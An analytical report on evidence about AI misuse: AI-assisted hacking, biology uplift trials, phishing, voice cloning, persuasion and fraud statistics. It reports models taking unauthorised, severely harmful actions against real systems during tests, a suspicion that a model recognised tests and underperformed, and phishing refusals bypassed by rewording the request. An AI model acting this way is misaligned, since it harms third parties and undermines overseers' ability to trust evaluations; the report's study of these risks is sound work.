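According to CNN and The Indian Express, Meta confirmed in August and Google in September that their models had also got into real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case at AISI, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

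Anthropic initially described its incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

These accidents are better evidence than any benchmark of whether hacking skills transfer to real systems, because nobody had simplified the targets. They are weaker evidence of whether a determined attacker could use the models against a chosen victim with good defences, because the models mostly broke into whatever they happened to reach.

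### Attacks by criminals and governments

In November 2025 Anthropic revealed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, a tool Anthropic sells to programmers, in a large spying operation, according to ABP Live's *OpenAI Says Its Next AI Models Could Create 'High' Cyber Threats*. Anthropic said that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work and that people had stepped in only at a few important decisions.

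Several governments reported AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026. The European Commission detected one on 22 October and temporarily shut down several applications. Britain's welfare department had to take some services offline in late November. On 25 November, Canada found a break-in in the system that issues its export permits, according to ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026).

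The attackers in the European case reportedly used a free, open-source program that uses a language model to carry out attacks largely on its own. Microsoft has found hackers linked to China and North Korea using the same program, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026).

Canadian officials say that attackers increasingly use AI to link several stages of an attack and repeat them against many targets. Many of the techniques and flaws are well known, and AI helps attackers find and use them faster. On this account, AI mainly adds speed and scale, and skilled people could have carried out many of the same attacks more slowly. Canada has not identified the attackers and says only that AI tools appear to have been involved. Anthropic gave AI's share of the work in the 2025 operation, but this is impossible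 for the autumn attacks because the public accounts leave out how much people did.

### Flaws found and repaired with AI

Defenders have used the same skills on a large scale. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. Mozilla has fixed many of them, and the model proposed some of the repairs. Earlier AI models had searched Firefox and missed these flaws, so defenders can't assume a program is safe after one search, since the next model may find more.

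Flaws also have to be repaired once they are found. The same model helped build working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, the widely used operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI has sent 304 critical findings to the maintainers with proposed repairs, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* in The Indian Express. Someone still has to review each repair, and users have to install it. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days.

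Smaller organisations can benefit too. When AISI tested its own research platform with several leading models, one of them found a five-step attack that would have let an ordinary user access other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding the attack cost less than £150 in AI use, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. But unlike AISI, many organisations don't employ security engineers who could understand and act on such a result.

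### How much warning did the tests give?

The 2025 spying operation was hard to foresee from test scores. Models then succeeded at about half of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, and Sonnet 4.5's horizon was only 16 minutes. A model at that level was probably still useful to spies because people made the main decisions, much of an intrusion consists of short steps, and a failed step often does an attacker little harm.

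Benchmark scores provided several months' warning of models that can attack on their own. In December 2025, after scores on its security problems rose from 27% to 76%, OpenAI warned that coming models might reach the High level. Astra reached the Critical level about nine months later. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, six months before the European Commission detected the attack on it. That gap is only suggestive, because nobody has said which model the attackers used or whether they needed one as capable as Mythos Preview.

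The testers expected AI to get better at hacking, but not so quickly. AISI expected the Zero Energy test to last beyond 2026, but a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The best early forecast of the real attacks was a May 2025 threat assessment, in which the NCSC predicted that by 2027 AI would help attackers exploit known flaws, and almost certainly do so faster (NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*). Canada described its attackers in very similar terms 18 months later. However, the NCSC expected AI to improve "elements" of an intrusion, which is much less than breaking into a protected network unaided.

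If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, one of them could match GPT-6 Astra, and perhaps solve Zero Energy, between January and April 2027.

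## Do high scores on biology tests mean that AI helps people make weapons?

Hacking happens on computers, so a model that can write an attack can often carry it out. Making a biological or chemical weapon also takes physical work, and a model that can explain the theory may not help much with that.

In 2022 Urbina and colleagues modified a drug-discovery model that generates new molecules and scores them. The model normally penalizes molecules that look toxic, but the researchers made it reward toxicity instead. In under six hours it generated tens of thousands of candidates, according to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*. Some were known chemical-warfare agents, and others were new structures that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The team published the result as a warning and left out the details.

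Proposing a molecule is much easier than making one. Nobody made or tested any of these candidates, so their toxicity is only a prediction, and molecules that look promising on a screen often fail in the laboratory. Someone who wanted to use one would still have to work out how to produce it, get the ingredients and survive handling it. The experiment is good evidence that a tool for designing medicines can easily be redirected to design toxic molecules, but it provides little evidence about how much closer that brings anyone to a weapon.

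### What the knowledge tests measure

In biology, the main worry is that general-purpose language models could give amateurs a specialist's knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions, written and reviewed by virologists, about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. A companion test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, asks similar questions about organisms that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons.

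The scores look low because the marking is strict. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every true statement and no false ones. If every question had six statements, someone who judged each statement correctly 78% of the time would get only about 22% of the questions right (0.78⁶), and someone with 61% accuracy would get about 5%. A fairly small difference in knowledge can therefore produce a large difference in scores.

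Experts working without AI or help from colleagues scored 22.2% on the virology test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 the best reasoning model outscored 94% of the virologists who took the test, even on questions from their own specialities. On the pathogen test, the models used in that study averaged 41.1% and experts averaged 31.0%.

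### Two trials with novices

To find out whether this knowledge helps people, researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people with AI perform than people without it. Two randomised or partly randomised trials published in February 2026 measured uplift in novices and got quite different results.

Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices written and computer tasks from eight sets of biology problems. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, to work either with or without AI. Everyone could search the internet.

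*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models, with the models' safety filters switched off. The participants worked without instruction on five tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is used in gene therapy. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks.

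| | Written and computer tasks | Laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Time | up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Models | mid-2025 | mid-2025 |
| Result without AI | about 5% correct | 6.6% completed the central tasks (5 of 76) |
| Result with AI | over 17% correct | 5.2% completed them (4 of 77) |
| Estimated effect of AI | odds of a correct answer multiplied by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87) | success rate on a typical task multiplied by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

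The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio, so accuracy rose by a smaller factor. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise an accuracy of 5% to about 18%, or some three and a half times the original, which is still a large effect. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts. Novices with AI also beat the experts on the pathogen test, but not on a test of molecular biology. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

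The laboratory result is too uncertain to show that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial could hardly detect a difference. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial like this would have missed it almost two times in three. After seeing the data, the team chose a model that pools all the tasks, which gave the estimate of 1.42. The interval around that estimate includes both a small loss and a 2.6-fold gain.

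There were signs of a modest benefit. People with AI got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They also succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of people without AI) and did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance.

Superforecasters and specialists had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Like the programmers in METR's study, they expected far more practical benefit from AI than the trial found.

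### Why the results differ

On a written test, the AI can do the whole task. Four in five of the novices who had AI said it gave them direct answers to key questions, and on most of the tests the models did better alone than the novices did with their help. In the laboratory, the AI could only advise someone who then had to do the work.

Much of AI's benefit on written tasks also seems to come from helping people find information. On one long virology problem, the researchers gave everyone the published paper it was based on. Novices without AI scored 58.2% and those with it scored 53.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison is weak because the models sometimes refused to help with this problem and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. But it is consistent with AI helping less once a person has the right document.

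Novices also ask worse questions than the experts who write benchmarks. An expert knows which details matter and can tell when an answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and 40% of those with access to AI never sent it a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos can show the hand movements.

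Tests also tend to use cleaner data than laboratories produce. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a set of 100 routine data problems in November 2026, argues that existing tests rely on images and charts chosen for publication and may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images common in everyday lab work.

### Is hands-on skill a lasting barrier?

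Some of the failures in the laboratory trial had nothing to do with manual skill, although many people read the trial as proof that biology depends on "tacit knowledge", know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. If they are right, better models would change little. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' notebooks and conversations for one task, which began with choosing the right materials and method at a computer.

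The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the correct materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, so hands-on work looked like the obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had asked for both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) finished. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers.

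Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that the reanalysis found, and they handle badly worded questions better. Both trials used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks of the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Some tacit knowledge is also easier to acquire than the rest. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish routine techniques, which a beginner can learn in weeks, from the judgement to diagnose failures that no manual covers, which takes years to develop. They consider only the second a serious barrier. More than half of the laboratory novices grew cells without any AI, which was more than the researchers had expected for a skill that people usually learn from a mentor.

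But over 93% of the participants in both groups failed to complete the central tasks after eight weeks, in a fully equipped laboratory, with the work already divided into steps. Hong and colleagues also left out obtaining materials, setting up the laboratory and joining the steps together. A real attempt would involve all of these, along with the risk of getting caught. Even if the models' mistakes had been corrected, 17 of the 29 people who received good advice would still have failed on the practical part.

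Laboratory skill therefore looks like a real barrier, though a lower one than the headline result implies, and nobody has measured how far 2026 models lower it. Repeating the trial with those models would be far more informative than another knowledge test, but the results would soon need updating if automated laboratories spread. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a Chinese system in which AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the equipment. People still built the system, prepared its supplies and dealt with some breakdowns, and its published demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells.

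There is little real-world evidence to test this against. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports that no public evidence shows an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own. The lack of public evidence is a weaker guide to whether AI has helped a person, who would have good reason to hide it.

### Experts and the developers' risk levels

Trials with novices also leave out the people who may gain most from AI. A trained biologist can spot bad advice, ask precise questions and do the practical work, so the AI only has to fill gaps in their knowledge.

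Developers have begun to test this in their own trials. In early trials, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and found that only Anthropic had run such a trial. Zhang and colleagues say that these trials found notable uplift, though a few able people could change the result in samples this small.

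In November 2026, Anthropic gave teams of experts 16 hours to work on one of two research scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. These are opinions, and METR's first trial with programmers showed that opinions can be badly wrong. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at literature searches and calculations, but misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

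Anthropic classifies its models by two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 places that model at CB-1 but below CB-2, and the company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Anthropic said it was less sure about Mythos 5 in June, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

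OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats that family of models as High for biological and chemical risk. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same rating, one level below its rating for hacking. Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests. Among outside testers, one organisation found large improvements, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. Thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back, in which case a low score would be weak evidence of low risk.

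A model can be rated CB-1 or High without anyone having demonstrated this much uplift in a laboratory. Anthropic first applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training make weapons. Novices in the laboratory trial had access to the same model without its filters and did not do significantly better. The precaution was still reasonable, because the company had to decide before the trial began and the trial could not exclude a 2.6-fold gain.

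The upper threshold, CB-2, is harder to apply. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* asks Anthropic for more human-run tests and for independent assessments, and notes that the company's newest automated test for CB-2 dates from May 2026. Thezvi objects that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have changed its mind. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding steps between the two thresholds, tied to the removal of particular obstacles, since Anthropic already adds protections before a model reaches CB-2.

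### The same ability in medicine

Gene therapies are often delivered in a capsid, the protein shell of a virus. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 found a new way to predict the structure of a whole capsid and accurately modelled 28 of the 34 it attempted, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. This could make therapies cheaper to design, but this result is also a computer prediction.

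Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialised biological models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked when the researchers made them. Such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. Trained scientists with a good laboratory turned these designs into working viruses, which nobody did with the toxic molecules of 2022. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* notes that the work also raised concern about applying similar methods to viruses that could cause pandemics.

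Safeguards that block novices also hinder this research. Claude Fable 5.2 passes most biology research requests to an older model, Opus 5, though it blocked about 40% fewer biology requests in early testing than the previous version, according to Help Net Security. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to try to use the strongest models for defence, by detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments. The lab has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Unlike a software fix, a vaccine still has to go through lab work, clinical trials and manufacturing before it protects anyone.

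## Have gains in language, speech and images automated fraud and propaganda?

Fraud and propaganda don't require the laboratory skills that hold back would-be weapon makers. A scam consists of words and perhaps a voice or a picture, all of which AI now produces cheaply. AI uses the same abilities to write marketing emails, narrate audiobooks, illustrate articles and answer customers' questions.

Brundage and colleagues made predictions in 2018 that can now be checked. They predicted large-scale spear phishing and thought that synthetic speech could become impossible to tell from a recording of the person it imitated. They also described propagandists faking videos of political leaders and sending personalised messages to voters in swing districts.

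### Writing and phishing

Researchers measure how well phishing works by sending people harmless imitations and counting how many click the link. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) describes a 2023 trial with 112 people in which up to 44% of recipients clicked the link in GPT-4's emails, compared with up to 79% for the best human-written ones.

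A year later, AI had caught up in a trial reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). Their software searched the web for information about each recipient, wrote a profile, and composed and sent an email without human help. Czybik and colleagues then ran a much larger trial on the staff of a university. The table compares the two trials.

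| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 101, mostly students and university staff | 7,741 university staff |
| Clicks on generic emails | 12% | 3.7% (AI-written), 4.1% (human-written) |
| Clicks on emails personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Clicks on emails by human experts | 54% | 24.2% |
| Cost of an AI email | about 4 cents | about 3 cents |
| Time to research and write one by hand | 34 minutes | 7 minutes |

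The first trial had only about 25 people in each group, so the true click rate for its AI emails could be from about 35% to 73%. Its human experts also wrote one email for their whole group, whereas in the second trial a senior researcher wrote a separate email to each of 100 people. The second trial may understate what AI can do, because it used small open-weight models and the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming. But the university also let the messages through its spam filter, which would have stopped some real ones.

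In the larger trial, people clicked on 10.0% of personalised emails and 3.7% of generic ones, but part of that difference comes from who received them. The researchers could personalise emails only for people with information online, and most of the generic emails went to people without any. They also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have information online. Around 7% of them clicked on the AI-written version and 5% on the human-written one. Among comparable people, personalisation therefore raised the click rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

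AI's main advantage was speed. The researcher spent 11 hours and 40 minutes on 100 emails and got 24 clicks. In the same time, the AI system could write about 930 emails at 45 seconds each, which would get about 93 clicks for $28. People with the longest personal profiles clicked 6.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for those with the shortest, apparently because the models became less factual when given a lot of material.

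Developers train models to refuse such work, but a phishing email looks much like an honest one. Heiding and colleagues found that most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when asked for an "email". Reuters and Heiding later tested nine chatbot-written scam emails on 108 older Americans, and about 11% of the volunteers clicked, according to Carrier Management (2025).

AI can also help catch phishing. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that such a filter would be usable, because one that wrongly blocked 15% of legitimate mail could still flag none of the 18 by chance.

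### Speech synthesis and voice cloning

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested clones of 220 people's voices made with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. When 304 listeners heard a clone and a real recording of the same speaker, they judged both voices to be the same person's about 80% of the time. Another 300 listeners, who knew that some clips were fake, correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

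In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan, Irvine and colleagues tested voice clones and real voices on groups of 50 listeners. In one experiment, listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, and in another, 70% and 72%. They judged only about 40% of synthetic voices that did not copy anyone to be human. The clips were single sentences with breaths and hesitations removed, and Barrington and colleagues found that people judge longer and unscripted speech more accurately.

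An accuracy of 61% is of little use on the telephone because most calls are genuine. If one call in 1,000 came from a voice clone, a listener with the accuracy Barrington and colleagues measured would wrongly suspect about 326 of the 999 genuine calls and have a 40% chance of missing the clone. Calling the person back on a known number works much better than listening carefully.

To succeed, an AI phone scam has to persuade the victim to comply as well as sound human. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) had 4,100 American adults listen to scam calls or read transcripts of them. Of these, 16.5% said they would or might comply, rising to as much as 36% for calls about a relative in distress. The best AI voices were about as persuasive as human callers. Participants had no money at stake, so their survey answers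 are a poor guide to how many people would actually pay.

The study found that human callers paid American wages would lose money, while several of the AI systems would make a profit. Many real scam callers work in countries where wages are far lower, and some work under duress, so switching to AI probably saves criminals less than this comparison suggests.

### Image generation and fakes

People can barely recognise AI-generated pictures any more, but they did better with video of political speeches. Barrington and colleagues cite a large study in which people were at least 80% accurate. Viewers know how a famous politician talks and what he or she is likely to say.

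The 2018 report focused mostly on political fakes and mentioned sexual ones only briefly, as an example of what platforms could do. Face-swapped pornography began to spread on Reddit in late 2017, and the site cracked down. But sexual fakes became the more common abuse. Deeptrace, a company that tracked fake videos, reported in 2019 that 96% of those it found online were pornography that used someone's likeness without consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026.

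Better detection would do little for the victims of sexual deepfakes, because these images humiliate the person in them even when everyone knows they are fake. A fake video of a president, by contrast, has to convince voters. Sexual fakes also need no audience beyond a school or an office. They could therefore spread as soon as the tools were easy to use, well before the pictures were good enough to deceive anyone.

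### Dialogue and persuasion

Researchers measure persuasion by asking people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. They compare the change with that of a control group that chats with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points more than a written message from the same model. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

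In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people in 18,978 typed conversations. AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary volunteers did, 5.6 points more than the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. Eight more hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI, did not significantly improve their results.

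The AI's lead came from how much it could write. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI also raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, and a fake charity could use the same skill.

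Other experiments give less reason to expect large political effects. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 5,267 people and found it no more persuasive than a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement. Voters may see an advertisement without choosing to, whereas the conversations in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues typically lasted 14 minutes and the participants were paid. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a chat with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but noted that such engagement may be hard to get outside a paid survey.

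Voters' limited attention restricts a chatbot's effect on opinion far more than the model's skill does. If a campaign's chatbot contacts a million voters and 1% of them talk to it long enough to shift by 13 points, about the AI's full effect in the comparison with debaters, average opinion among the million shifts by 0.13 points. If two-fifths of that shift lasts a month, about 0.05 points remain.

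### What companies and police can see

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 for breaking its rules. They included scammers, hackers and covert influence operations. Another OpenAI report, *Scam operations* (2025), describes groups, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation and translation. The company's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes others who used it to make romance and investment scams more engaging and to hide that the writer was not a native speaker. Brundage and colleagues had predicted that attackers might no longer need to speak their victims' language.

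Propagandists use AI in much the same way. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer to criticise the United States. The operation also asked ChatGPT for code to automate its log-ins and manage several social networks at once. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to decide when more than 100 fake accounts should like, share or comment on posts. None of the operation's content went viral. Google reported in January 2025 that government-backed groups were using its Gemini model mainly to speed up research, translation and drafting.

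These reports are good evidence of how criminals work, but not of how many there are. Each company sees only its own users, and the number of networks it bans depends partly on how hard it searches for them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that one Chinese influence operator used several AI models. No company sees the phishing emails that people write by running open-weight models on their own computers, as Czybik and colleagues did.

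Police statistics on AI fraud rely on reports from victims, who may not know what tricked them. The FBI first published separate figures for AI in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that involved AI, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That is about 2% of the 1,008,597 internet crime complaints that year and 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses, using the totals in PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. The true share is probably higher, since people who cannot recognise a cloned voice will not report one. But some complaints could mention AI for another reason, such as a fake investment scheme that promised profits from AI trading.

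The average loss per AI complaint was about $40,000, twice the average for all complaints. This doesn't show that AI made the scams more effective, because a larger share of the AI losses came from investment scams, which tend to take large sums from each victim. Investment scams made up $632 million, or 71%, of the AI losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, compared with 41% of losses overall.

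Total losses rose by 26% between 2024 and 2025. Complaints rose by 17% and the average loss by 7%, so most of the growth came from more victims reporting. We would expect this if AI mainly increased the number of attempts, but fraud was growing quickly before criminals had language models. Reported losses roughly tripled from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022. In Britain, where criminals had the same tools, losses from payments that fraudsters tricked customers into making fell by 2% in 2024, according to the banks' trade body, UK Finance.

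### Why the 2024 elections were not flooded with effective fakes

In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call that used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington and colleagues report that a political consultant had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with ElevenLabs, which offered voice cloning from $5 a month. Officials fined the consultant $6 million and the telephone company that carried the calls $1 million. Biden won the primary easily.

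Few fakes in 2024 had a measurable effect. Meta said that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. The Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of political AI content from the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that propagandists could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI, by misleadingly editing or captioning real footage.

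Propaganda was already cheap to make, so the cost that AI removed had not been holding propagandists back. They still had to get their material past platforms that remove fake accounts and persuade audiences who mostly trust sources they already know. In fraud, skilled labour was a large part of the cost. A criminal also profits from each victim separately, whereas an election campaign has to move thousands of votes in the right places by a fixed date. These differences probably explain why AI has helped fraudsters more than propagandists, although the crime figures are too poor to prove it.

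People's limited attention may not protect elections for long. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company or government that controlled one of these chatbots would already have an audience, and could use the AI's advantage in long conversations to influence the people who started them.
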